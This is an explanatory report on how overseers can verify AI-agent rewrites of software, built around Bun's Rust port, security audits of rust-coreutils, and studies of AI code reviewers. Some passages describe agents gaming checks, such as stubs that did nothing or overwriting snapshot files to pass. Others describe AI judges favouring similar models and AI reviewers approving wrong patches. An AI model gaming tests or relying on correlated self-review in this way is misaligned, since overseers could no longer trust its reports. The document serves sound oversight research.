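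In the third case, the code was unfinished. Bun keeps a list of long filenames, with a main section and overflow blocks for when that section fills up. Each block in the Zig version held 2,048 names. The agent that ported this code put in 64 as a stand-in and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real number, but none did. Sumner's figures fit the formula

limit = 8,192 + 4,095 × (names per block),

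which gives about 8.4 million names for blocks of 2,048 and 270,272 for blocks of 64. Some real projects have more files than that. The Zig code also had an off-by-one error at the very end of the list, which the agents had copied. It had hardly mattered when the end was 8.4 million names away. With the lower limit, users reached it and Rust's bounds check stopped the program. The Zig version for Mac and Linux had no such check and would have written past the end of the list.

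The fourth is cosmetic. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which resets the text colour. Zig replaced the markers while compiling, before the program inserted any names into the message. The Rust function received the finished message and searched all of it for markers. One command prints package names as clickable links, which end in a backslash. The function treated the backslash as part of the `<r>` that followed, so the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`.

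| Regression | What a test would have needed |
|---|---|
| Vanishing assertion | a release build, a React project and an edit that triggers the faulty reload |
| Odd-length text | a UTF-16 file with one byte too many |
| Filename limit | more than 270,272 long filenames |
| Colour markers | an exact comparison of what the update command prints |

Differential fuzzing would have quickly found the second problem, the crash on odd-length UTF-16 files. About one random file in 65,536 starts with the two-byte mark for UTF-16, and half of those have an odd length, so a million random files would include about eight that crash the port but not the original. Random inputs would almost never reach the filename limit, but searching the comments for the word "until" might have revealed it.

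Two agents had reviewed every line of the port and missed the assertion. A person who knows both languages could miss it too, because the code looks correct. Once someone has found one such mistake, the others are easier to find, because a mechanical port tends to turn the same Zig pattern into the same Rust pattern everywhere. The overseer can then have an agent check every `debug_assert!` for a call with side effects.

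### Leftover notes and copied faults

The filename limit was one of many unresolved issues. While porting, the agents left notes in the code about work to finish or verify, and three weeks after the merge the team worked through 2,327 of them. Sumner (2026), in *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog*, reports that about 1,240 were out of date. About 495 led to a fix or to a check that someone had put off. Another 101 stayed open because the changes were too risky to make in bulk, including some to the way Bun shares memory between threads.

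Some of the fixes restored missing behaviour. A function for opening a web address now "actually spawns the opener", which suggests that it had previously done nothing. If so, it resembled the stubs that Sumner had banned a month earlier, and more than a million assertions had failed to detect it. One fix also made a second bug reachable. That bug crashed Bun when a program started two servers in a certain mode, but the tests caught it.

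The notes also record inherited defects that the agents had recognised. In the code that reads the CSS `font` property, a condition is the wrong way round. The port keeps it, with a comment that the Zig code had it that way and that it is a "likely upstream bug". According to CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer of the change, this makes Bun fail on valid settings such as `italic small-caps 16px serif`. Elsewhere, the Zig code failed to count one user of a shared resource, so Bun could shut the resource down while it was still in use. The port reproduces this bug too, with the word "Mirrored" at the end of a comment describing it.

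Copying these faults was correct under Sumner's instructions. The comments help an overseer, because an agent that reads the source closely enough to copy a bug can also report it. An overseer could ask for a separate list of all such cases. Bun's team instead removed about 18,000 lines of comments that referred to Zig, including notes on where the two versions differed, because it now regards the Rust code as a program in its own right.

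### Critics and early users

Sumner had announced the release for 7 July. It came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, ending the longest gap between Bun releases since 2022. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists eleven announcements made before the release, several of which promised dates that were then missed. Piirainen, who had moved all of his own projects to Bun, grants that software is often late. The version also contained a great deal of other work, so the delay can't all be attributed to the port. Still, someone planning a similar rewrite should allow for those 14 weeks as well as the 11 days.

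The critics also doubt that people can keep up with the volume of changes. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August, according to Piirainen, the project had more than 5,000 from all sources. Open proposals aren't yet part of the program, so their number doesn't prove that unread code got in. But Piirainen also counted a month's commits, and found 790 from Sumner and 15,800 from the automated account. The automated account therefore averaged more than 500 commits a day, too many for a small team to have read them all carefully.

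Piirainen also objects to the number of blocks marked "unsafe". Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the keyword in July, covering roughly 4% of the lines. Most of these blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Piirainen thinks the number suggests that the rewrite failed to deliver the memory safety that motivated it. That goes too far, since the compiler now checks the other 96% of the code for memory errors, which it didn't do before the rewrite. But a memory error in unsafe code can corrupt data anywhere in the program, so the 4% figure doesn't measure the remaining danger.

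A faithful port preserves the quality of the original code along with its behaviour. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blames Bun's own code for its problems. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) describes the Zig team's horror at Bun's programming practices, and his complaints, in a passage Piirainen quotes, include "abuse of assertions". He has an obvious interest in defending Zig, but one of the 19 regressions did come from an assertion that should never have done real work.

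Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before the public release, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". This is substantial evidence because many people use Claude Code. However, their use tests only the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs, and Claude Code is Anthropic's own product.

The cloud company Prisma had trouble with memory leaks in the stable version, and with database connections that didn't recover when a virtual machine paused and resumed. It tested the rewrite against the same failures and put it into production. Prisma's conclusion, which it calls "deliberately modest", is that the rewrite behaved better than the stable release under the conditions that matter to Prisma, but that the unsafe and translated code still needed review.

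### What turned up after the release

To count the defects a port introduced, an overseer has to separate them from the effects of other changes. This is difficult for Bun 1.4. In the release post, *Bun 1.4*, Jarred Sumner, Ciro Spaciari and colleagues (2026) mark the modules for two versions of the web protocol HTTP as rewritten. The release also has a new module loader, reimplemented data streams and a different way of allocating memory.

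In other changes, the team deliberately abandoned old behaviour. In Bun 1.3, a test that checked whether a list containing NaN ("not a number") contained NaN would pass. In 1.4 it fails, as it does in Jest, the test runner that Bun imitates. A comparison with the old Bun would report a divergence, although the team wants the new result. Bun in effect has two kinds of reference, its own previous version for the port and programs such as Node.js for compatibility, and their behaviour differs.

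| Date | What turned up | Did the port cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| By 5 June | About 495 notes that led to a fix or an overdue check | Yes, where there was a fault |
| By 8 July | 19 known regressions | Yes, according to Sumner |
| 4 September | 15 problems labelled as regressions in 1.4.0 | The release notes give no causes |
| 5 September | 2 regressions introduced by 1.4.1 | No, later work did |

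The 15 problems appear among the 202 fixes in Jarred Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026). Some would have been hard for users to miss. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out early, and some downloads lost their last part if the server closed the connection during an upload. On Macs, Bun couldn't find certain addresses inside a company's private network.

At least one of the 15 probably has nothing to do with the port. Converting an array that contains itself to text caused an error, which broke a graphics library. JavaScriptCore, the engine that Bun takes from Apple's Safari browser, handles that conversion, and the agents didn't translate the engine. Others could come from the port or from something else. The team could find out by running each failing case on the last Zig build and on the first Rust build after the merge. If only the Rust build fails, the port caused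 the failure.

Dylan Conway's *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) describes the two regressions that came from 1.4.1 itself and were fixed the next day. Bun also breaks things when nobody is changing its language, so some of the 15 would probably have occurred anyway.

After the merge, the team added checks that would have been useful before it. Sumner reports that fuzzers had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times by July, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner, Spaciari and colleagues report that a Claude Code session also did differential testing, continuously generating inputs and comparing the outputs of pre-release builds with those of two references, Bun 1.3.14 and Node.js. They don't say how many of the 2,900 issues fixed since Bun 1.3 this testing uncovered.

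The team tested a later port more directly. In October, Bun gained a type checker, ported from Microsoft's typescript-go, which looks for mistakes in TypeScript programs without running them. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports that it passes all 51,210 tests in the official conformance suite, but adds that for something this complex "conformance tests aren't enough". So the team deliberately broke the configuration of 72 popular projects and compared the new checker's errors with those from Microsoft's version. Every error had to match in its file, line, column and code. Breaking the projects was a good choice because a healthy project produces few or no errors, and two checkers that both report nothing are easy to mistake for equivalent ones.

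### Smaller ports and other checks

Bun's acceptance check was a large test suite. Other ports have used checks that record different things, and each suits some programs better than others.

| Port | Acceptance check | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| MiniJinja, from Rust to Go | snapshot tests | anything without a saved output |
| The Opus audio codec, to Rust | fuzzing | behaviour that the generated inputs rarely trigger |
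| Codex CLI, from Rust to Python | benchmark scores | how it behaves on any single task |
| A legacy system (August 2026) | outputs and database state | effects outside both, such as emails or running time |

MiniJinja fills in text templates, for example to produce web pages. A snapshot test saves the original's output to a file, and the port has to reproduce it. Snapshot tests work well for a program that turns text into text, and the saved files, like Bun's suite, don't depend on the programming language. The overseer should make sure that the agent can't change these files, since the easiest way to pass is to overwrite a snapshot with the port's own output.

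An audio codec compresses sound and restores it. Fuzzing can supply far more test inputs than anyone would save as snapshots, but the overseer has to decide what counts as agreement with the original program. A harness can compare restored sound sample by sample, with a tolerance for rounding. Compressed files are harder to compare, because two different files can sound equally good.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, sends requests to an AI model whose answers vary, so an exact comparison could fail even between two runs of the same version. A benchmark score avoids this problem by counting only the tasks the program completes, but it is a much weaker test of equivalence. If the original and the port each solve 60 out of 100 tasks, they might solve the same 60, or they might have only 20 in common and differ on the other 80. Even if both versions had a true success rate of 60%,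 their scores on 100 independent tasks could easily differ by 10 points by chance. An overseer can learn more by running each task several times on both versions and comparing the success rates task by task.

Checking the database matters in business software because what a program stores may be more important than what it outputs. Suppose the old and new versions of an order system both reply "order accepted", but the new one stores the order twice. A harness that compares only the replies will miss the error, and the customer will receive two parcels. To compare the databases, the harness has to start both programs from identical copies of the data and ignore values that legitimately vary, such as the time of the order. If it also ignores automatically generated order numbers, it may miss an error in how the program links records.

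### Why the successes are hard to generalise from

People are more likely to write about a port that worked than about one they abandoned. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 teams try a rewrite and half succeed. If 80% of the successful teams publish an account and 10% of the others do, readers will see 16 successes and 2 failures, a success rate of 89% instead of 50%. Sumner didn't expect his experiment to work when he began, and he probably wouldn't have written a blog post about a week-long trial he had abandoned.

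The people who wrote these accounts are also judging their own work. Sumner decided when the port was ready to merge and which problems counted as regressions, and his employer benefits from a favorable account. Because Bun is open source, outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can read the release notes, and Lockwood and Piirainen counted proposals and commits. But those counts measure activity, and neither critic compared the new version's failure rate with the old one's.

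It is also unclear what to compare the result with. Sumner says that Bun 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that occur in 1.3.14, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing such bugs one at a time in Zig. Piirainen suggests putting the same AI effort into cleaning up the Zig code instead. Sumner had planned something similar before he tried the rewrite, with new Zig types to keep track of memory. Nobody has tried such a cleanup with the 64 agents, 11 days and $165,000 used for the rewrite, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from Rust and how much from having agents look for mistakes throughout the program.

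## Evidence on speed, security, ease of change and origin

Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after it switched to the Rust version of Bun, according to Sumner, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A harness that compares only outputs would not have shown that gain, or a loss of the same size. It also would not show how well a rewrite resists attack, how easy it is to change, or whether its owner has the right to distribute it. An overseer can measure some of these properties in both programs and compare the results, but examining the reference program cannot settle the rest.

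### A database limit that became a rule

Bitcoin keeps its record of payments on many computers, called nodes. About every ten minutes, computers called miners add a new batch of transactions, called a block, on top of the last valid block, and each node checks it. The nodes therefore have to agree on which blocks are valid, but in March 2013 some nodes accepted a block that others rejected.

Version 0.8 of the main Bitcoin program had replaced its database, Berkeley DB, with LevelDB. People made this change, which was much smaller than a full rewrite. Berkeley DB uses locks to stop operations from interfering with each other, and programmers have to set the maximum number of locks. Bitcoin's limit was 10,000, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin network shaken by blockchain fork* (2013). Block 225,430 affected more than 5,000 transactions at once and needed more locks than the limit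 allowed. Some nodes running older versions ran out of locks and rejected the block, while nodes running version 0.8 accepted it.

The network now had two competing records of who had paid whom. About 60% of the mining power was extending the record with the large block, so the split was not going to resolve itself. According to *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013), two large groups of miners went back to version 0.7 at considerable cost to themselves, which put most of the mining power behind the older nodes' record. In the meantime, someone had spent the same coins twice as an experiment.

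Andresen concludes that the lock limit "implicitly had become a network consensus rule". Developers knew that the database could run out of locks. A bug report from a year earlier, *Large blockchain re-orgs can fail* (2012), describes this happening when a node switched from one version of the record to another. But developers had not realised that a single valid block could cause it too. The test network had already processed blocks of the maximum size, which seemed to cover the worst case, but a smaller block could need more locks. Testing `atoi` on every four-byte text leaves a similar gap, because none of those texts contains a large number.

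A harness can check whether a node accepts a block, so it could have caught the difference if it had been given a block with enough inputs. Replaying old blocks would not have helped, because none had that many inputs. Andresen thinks that running many random transactions on the test network might have revealed the problem.

The number of locks a block needed depended on how each node's database file was laid out on disk, so two nodes running the same old version could disagree. This complicates any comparison of this kind. A filter like ProgramBench's, which drops tests with varying results, might have discarded the one block that mattered. It is better for an overseer to list such inputs separately and find out what their results depend on.

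The developers then removed the accidental rule in stages. For two months, version 0.8.1 imitated it by rejecting blocks that would probably need more than 10,000 locks, which gave users of older versions time to upgrade or raise their limit to 537,000. On 16 August 2013 the network accepted a block that cut off the nodes that had done neither. A team that finds an accidental limit in its own reference could likewise copy it first, warn the people who depend on it, and drop it later.

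### Right answers that cost more

A port can return every answer correctly and still be too slow to use. Suppose a database uses a sorted index to find customers by number. Each step halves the remaining candidates, so a search among *n* customers takes about log₂ *n* steps. An agent's port returns the same customer but reads the list from the beginning until it finds the number, which takes *n*/2 steps on average.

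| Customers | Steps with the index | Steps reading the list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 50 | about 7 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 5,000 | about 380 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 500,000 | 25,000 |

At a millionth of a second per step, each search in the port takes an unnoticeable 50 microseconds with 100 customers, but half a second with a million. Timing both programs on one small test would reveal very little. An overseer learns more by timing them at several sizes, with repeated runs on the same machine, and checking whether the ratio of the port's time to the original's grows. A port that takes twice as long at every size may be acceptable, but a ratio that grows with the amount of data usually means that the port uses a worse method.

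Some benchmarks now score resources as well as behaviour. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild 18 electronic circuits, including processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. The agents could set each circuit's input pins and read its output pins but could not look inside. They submitted a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. In one setting, the agents learned little more than each pin's width and direction. In the other, they also learned what the circuit was for and what each pin did. Six combinations of model and agent software made three attempts at each circuit in each setting, for a total of 648 attempts.

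Hidden tests compare the two circuits' outputs at every tick of the clock. If a submission passes all of them, it also gets an efficiency score:

*S* = (*P*_ref / *P*) × (*A*_ref / *A*) × (*D*_ref / *D*),

where *P* is power, *A* is the area of the gates and *D* is the delay, which limits how fast the circuit can run. The total reward is

*r* = ½*F* + ½*S* if every test passes, and ½*F* otherwise,

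where *F* is the share of tests passed, with longer tests counting for more. The reference itself scores 1. Efficiency has to wait for a full pass because a circuit that does nothing is very small and uses hardly any power.

Of the 648 submissions, 102 passed every test, and 83 of those both took up more area and used more power than the reference. The median passing submission took up 29% more area and used 33% more power, with almost the same delay. In one of the better results, an agent inferred from the pins alone that the circuit computed a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Its version passed all 101 tests with 15.8% more area, 17.3% more power and about 1% more delay, so its score was 1 / (1.158 × 1.173 × 1.01), or about 0.73. Only 11 submissions scored above 1.

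The two strongest models also came out in a different order on correctness and on efficiency.

| Model and setting | Passed every test (of 54) | Area, relative to the reference | Power | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, pins only | 20 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pins only | 21 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, purpose described | 25 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, purpose described | 21 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.75 |

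The last three columns are averages over the submissions that passed, and the two models passed on partly different circuits, so some of the gap between them may reflect the different circuits. The references were also hard to beat, because Gou and colleagues started from open-source designs and optimised them, keeping a revision only if it lowered the product of power, area and delay. An owner's ageing circuit would probably be easier to beat.

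Speed, memory and power are the easiest of the hidden properties to check, because the overseer can measure the reference on each of them, using any workload. The owner still has to set the limits, such as how much slower the rewrite may be and on which tasks.

### Security flaws in Ubuntu's core utilities

The GNU core utilities are small commands that Linux scripts use constantly, such as `cp` for copying files and `rm` for deleting them. The uutils project has reimplemented them in Rust. People rather than agents wrote most of that code, but it is the best-documented case of what a security audit finds in a rewrite meant to match an existing program.

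Canonical, which develops the Linux system Ubuntu, made the Rust version the default in Ubuntu 25.10 so that it would get real use before 26.04, a release with long-term support. Canonical hired the security firm Zellic because its own review had raised serious concerns. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 113 issues in two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. The first round covered the most security-sensitive tools and found 73 of them. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists seven of those 73 issues as critical, 11 as high impact, 29 as medium and 26 as low.

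The uutils developers fixed the vast majority of the flaws. Even so, Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, and Canonical postponed its goal of using only the Rust tools to 26.10. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) attributes this to a type of race condition and lists the 44 flaws that received public vulnerability numbers. Funk found three of them still present in a fully updated copy of 26.04. However, Funk works on the rival GNU tools and admits that this may lead to overestimating how much the bugs matter in practice.

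In a race of this type, a program looks up a file by name to check that it is safe, then looks it up by name again to act on it. Between the two lookups, another user of the same machine can replace the file with a link to a different one. The program then uses its privileges to act on that other file. At least ten of the 44 flaws are of this general kind.

The tool `mkfifo`, which creates a channel for passing data between programs, shows why comparing results misses such flaws. The Rust version created the channel with permissions that let anyone use it, then looked the channel up by name and restricted its permissions. The GNU version sets the right permissions when it creates the channel and does not follow a link afterwards. Both versions leave a channel with the same permissions, so a harness that inspects the result finds no difference.

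The answer is in the order of the reference's requests to the operating system. Funk recorded those requests for both tools with a standard tracing program, and the extra step is clearly visible. Comparing complete traces automatically would produce constant false alarms, because two correct programs rarely make identical requests. An overseer could instead check the traces for specific differences, such as the rewrite looking up a name twice where the original looks it up once.

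Many of the other flaws were ordinary divergences that a more thorough harness could have caught.

| Flaw in the Rust version | What a harness would have to include |
|---|---|
| `chmod` reports success although it failed on an earlier file | exit codes, in a test where only the last file succeeds |
| `nohup` saves output in a file that other users can read | the permissions of every file written |
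| `comm` replaces some bytes in its input | input that is not valid text |
| `mkfifo` restricts access in a second step | the requests to the operating system, or a simulated attacker |

None of these is a memory error. Several other flaws arise because Rust's normal text type can hold only valid Unicode, while Unix allows almost any bytes in file names and data. As a result, `sort` crashed on certain file names, `ln` refused to link to files with such names, and `printenv` omitted certain settings. The same mismatch in assumptions about text also made Bun crash on files with an odd number of bytes. A harness that uses random bytes in file names and inputs would quickly find most of these flaws.

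A rewrite can also change whose code the program's owner depends on. One reader who replied to Ubuntu's announcement counted 523 entries in the Rust version's list of software packages, and quoted the audit report's statement that the auditors had not evaluated how the tools are built and packaged. Some of those packages may serve only for testing or for other operating systems. Output tests don't reveal changes in outside packages, but an overseer can easily find them by comparing the two programs' package lists.

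### Bugs that the original had already fixed

The developers of an old program have usually fixed many security holes, and a rewrite may reintroduce them. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked for this in SafeLibs, their project in which agents rewrote 24 widely used C libraries in Rust. They had given the agents information about each library's past vulnerabilities, other than memory errors, with instructions not to repeat them. Another agent then searched the new code once, using the same information, and on average reported several reintroduced vulnerabilities per library.

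Bajaj and colleagues give no totals for this finding and do not say how many of these reports they confirmed. They say elsewhere in the paper that most of their agents' suspicions about Windows drivers were false alarms. The searching agent also had information about which bugs to look for, so the result provides little evidence of how many an attacker without that history would find. Still, it suggests that a warning in the instructions is weak protection.

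These bugs are easier to detect than the inherited memory errors in Chen and colleagues' tests because the current version of the original has the fix, so the two programs will behave differently on an input that used to trigger the bug. Developers often save such an input as a test when they fix a vulnerability, and an overseer can run all the saved inputs from the original's history on the rewrite. No single input reliably triggers a fault such as a race, so somebody has to compare the repaired section of the old code with the corresponding section of the new code.

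### Whether the next change gets harder

Owners often order a rewrite because they want to keep changing the program. Reviewers can judge readability, but it is more useful to know whether later work on the code succeeds. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ordinary modifications, which are much smaller than rewrites.

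One study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For each sequence, an agent made all three changes, building on its own work. The same agent also made the second and third changes starting from the human developers' code. The task, the model and the hidden tests were the same both times, so any systematic difference had to come from the inherited code. Five agent systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at the same change.

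The agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. If success also requires the tests for all earlier changes to pass, the gap grows to 14 points. The next table uses this stricter definition.

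| Agent's code at the start of the task | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not yet done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

Nearly all the damage came from old failures that the agents carried forward. Part of the gap in the middle row follows from the definition, since an agent that inherits a failing test must fix that failure as well as complete the new task. But those agents also scored 7.6 points lower on the new task alone. In one project, an agent wrote a faulty method for splitting text into lines and then copied the mistake into the next feature.

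When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the next agent did about as well with it as with the developers' code. The difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code (confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1), so any disadvantage is probably small. Pan and colleagues also checked six properties of the agents' changes, such as their size and complexity, and found none associated with failure on the next task. But they had only 36 such failures to analyse, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

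Their crontab example shows that code can pass its tests and still cause failures when the program is changed later. The project reads the schedules that Unix systems use to run jobs at set times. An agent had to make it work under Python 3, which lacks a function called `xrange` that the old code used. The human developers defined a substitute once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that its task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for that change and the next one. But later code in the project's history relied on the substitute, and when the agent had to add a small feature for ranges of weekdays, 8 of the 10 tests failed because `xrange` didn't exist.

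If agents will maintain the rewritten program, a large test suite that passes may matter more than how tidy the code looks. But the evidence comes from small projects, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' typical change was 17 lines. It doesn't cover human maintainers, and poor organisation probably does more harm in a program of half a million lines that somebody has to understand before changing it.

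An overseer could apply the same paired design to a rewrite. An agent would make the same 20 changes to separate copies of the old and new programs, and the overseer would compare how many succeed and what they cost. The old program then serves as a baseline for ease of change, which the overseer can't measure just by running it. With only 20 changes, a difference of three successes could easily be chance. The baseline may also be low, since many owners want a rewrite precisely because the old code is hard to change.

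### Where the code came from

In March 2026, the Python library chardet, which detects the character encoding of text files, switched from the LGPL, its licence for twenty years, to the MIT licence with version 7.0.0. The LGPL is a "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms, while the MIT licence has no such condition. The maintainer presented version 7.0.0 as a new program written from scratch with an AI coding agent. The library's original author objected that a rewrite by people exposed to the old code is still bound by the old licence.

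The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found a similarity of at most 1.29% between the new version and the previous one. JPlag ignores layout, comments and variable names, breaks each program into a sequence of basic elements, and calculates the share of elements in matching runs.

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), who take no side in the dispute, tested whether a low score is evidence that a rewrite was made independently. They gave agents full access to the source code of six copyleft Python projects, told them to rewrite it and had them repair the result until it passed a fixed set of behavioural tests. No person edited the code. If rewrites made with access to the original can score low, a low score can't show that an agent worked without it.

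Of 54 rewrites that the researchers asked the agents to design from the ground up, 42 had a similarity to the original below 25%, and six were below 5%. Unrelated programs in the study were up to 10.5% similar by coincidence, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their originals. Chardet's 1.29% is in the same range, so it could be the score of an independent program or of a rewrite by an agent that had read every line of the original.

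The scores also varied a great deal between identical runs. Three attempts by the same model at the same project, with the same instructions, produced similarities of 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Repeating a run accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model for almost none. Anyone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent a few times and publish the best result. If each run has a 78% chance of falling below 25%, as 42 out of 54 suggests, the chance that at least one of three does is

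1 − (1 − 0.78)³ ≈ 0.99.

In the experiment, it happened for all 18 combinations of project and model.

A high JPlag score is still informative. When agents were instructed to keep the original's file layout, the median similarity was 64%, and JPlag detected the resemblance, as it was designed to.

The researchers looked for better evidence of each rewrite's origin in its outside libraries and its distinctive names and constants. The rewrites kept 54% of their originals' outside libraries, while unrelated projects shared only 10%. But one of the researchers also wrote an independent program for the same purpose as each original, without copying from it, and these programs shared 54% on average too. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of copying, since a face-swapping tool, for example, needs much the same image libraries whoever writes it. Better methods might still distinguish rewrites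 from independent programs, because this comparison used only one independent program per project, all written by the same person, who extended them after seeing the first results.

Establishing where a rewrite's code came from requires evidence about how it was written. Similarity to the reference is easy to measure but can't settle the question, because two identical files could have different histories. Before AI, companies that needed an independent version used a clean room, in which one team studied the original and wrote a specification, and a second team that had never seen the source wrote the program. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a US court held that a rewrite made this way did not infringe copyright. The court compared the programs only after setting aside elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints.

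Moumoula and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims that an agent's rewrite is independent keep the prompts, the logs and a record of the files the agent could open. This favours letting the agent run the original but not read it. That separation has to be built into the agent's workspace, though it can't extend to the training data.

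## Evidence on tests and reviews made by AI models

An agent that rewrites a program often writes the tests and the harness too, and other agents may review the code, as Bun's reviewers did in separate contexts. These checks are useful to an overseer only if they catch the writing agent's mistakes. Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and a model's checks may likewise miss the cases that its code gets wrong.

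### How often two models make the same mistake

The largest measurements of how often models make the same mistakes come from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company picked the same wrong option more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

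An AI judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues tested this by grading models against another model's answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, and often overrated those from its own company the most. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

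Accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on this formula:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

In the simplest version, *c*_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The full measure also accounts for whether the wrong answers are the same and for the probability each model gives to each option.

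They then had nine models judge written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

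Epoch AI reported a related bias in November 2026, finding that models preferred their own output to better human work. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so the problem may not go away with better models. These percentages don't carry over directly to code, because an exam question has only a few wrong answers and a program can be wrong in countless ways.

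### Reviewing code that looks right

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, ran a direct test on code. They had three Claude models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, in most cases because they failed a stricter set of tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, and the table shows the results for the lowest and highest.

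| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

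Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six submitted patches is wrong, Opus at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those accepted. That improvement is worth 12 cents, but it is not enough to justify accepting a rewrite.

The label "wrong" may not fit 32 of the 55 accepted patches, because the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. A reviewer of a faithful rewrite could settle most such questions by running the reference program.

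Shen and colleagues also repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, and none of the verdicts changed, so asking the same reviewer again would have caught nothing new. Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches when it relied on its memory of Django's official fix, compared with 54 of 117 in the other reviews. Those patches may have been harder, but the result matters for anyone porting a well-known open-source program, because the reviewer may check the code against its memory of the original.

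Models did worse still in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). When asked whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In *Broken by Default* (2026), by contrast, models recognised 70 of 89 security flaws in code they had written. The tasks were very different, however. All 89 pieces of code were vulnerable, so a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, and the models knew they were looking for security flaws. An overseer may learn more by asking a narrow question, such as whether any assertion in the port does work that a release build will skip, than by asking whether the port is correct.

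*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer who sees only the code can only compare it with itself. In a rewrite, the reviewer can compare the new code with the original program, provided the reviewer can run that program or read its source.

### Adding a reviewer from another company

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether reviews by two different models catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. The test used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

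Separately, those two reviews found 56 and 64 errors. If they had missed errors independently, together they should have found

150 × [1 − (1 − 56/150)(1 − 64/150)] ≈ 96.

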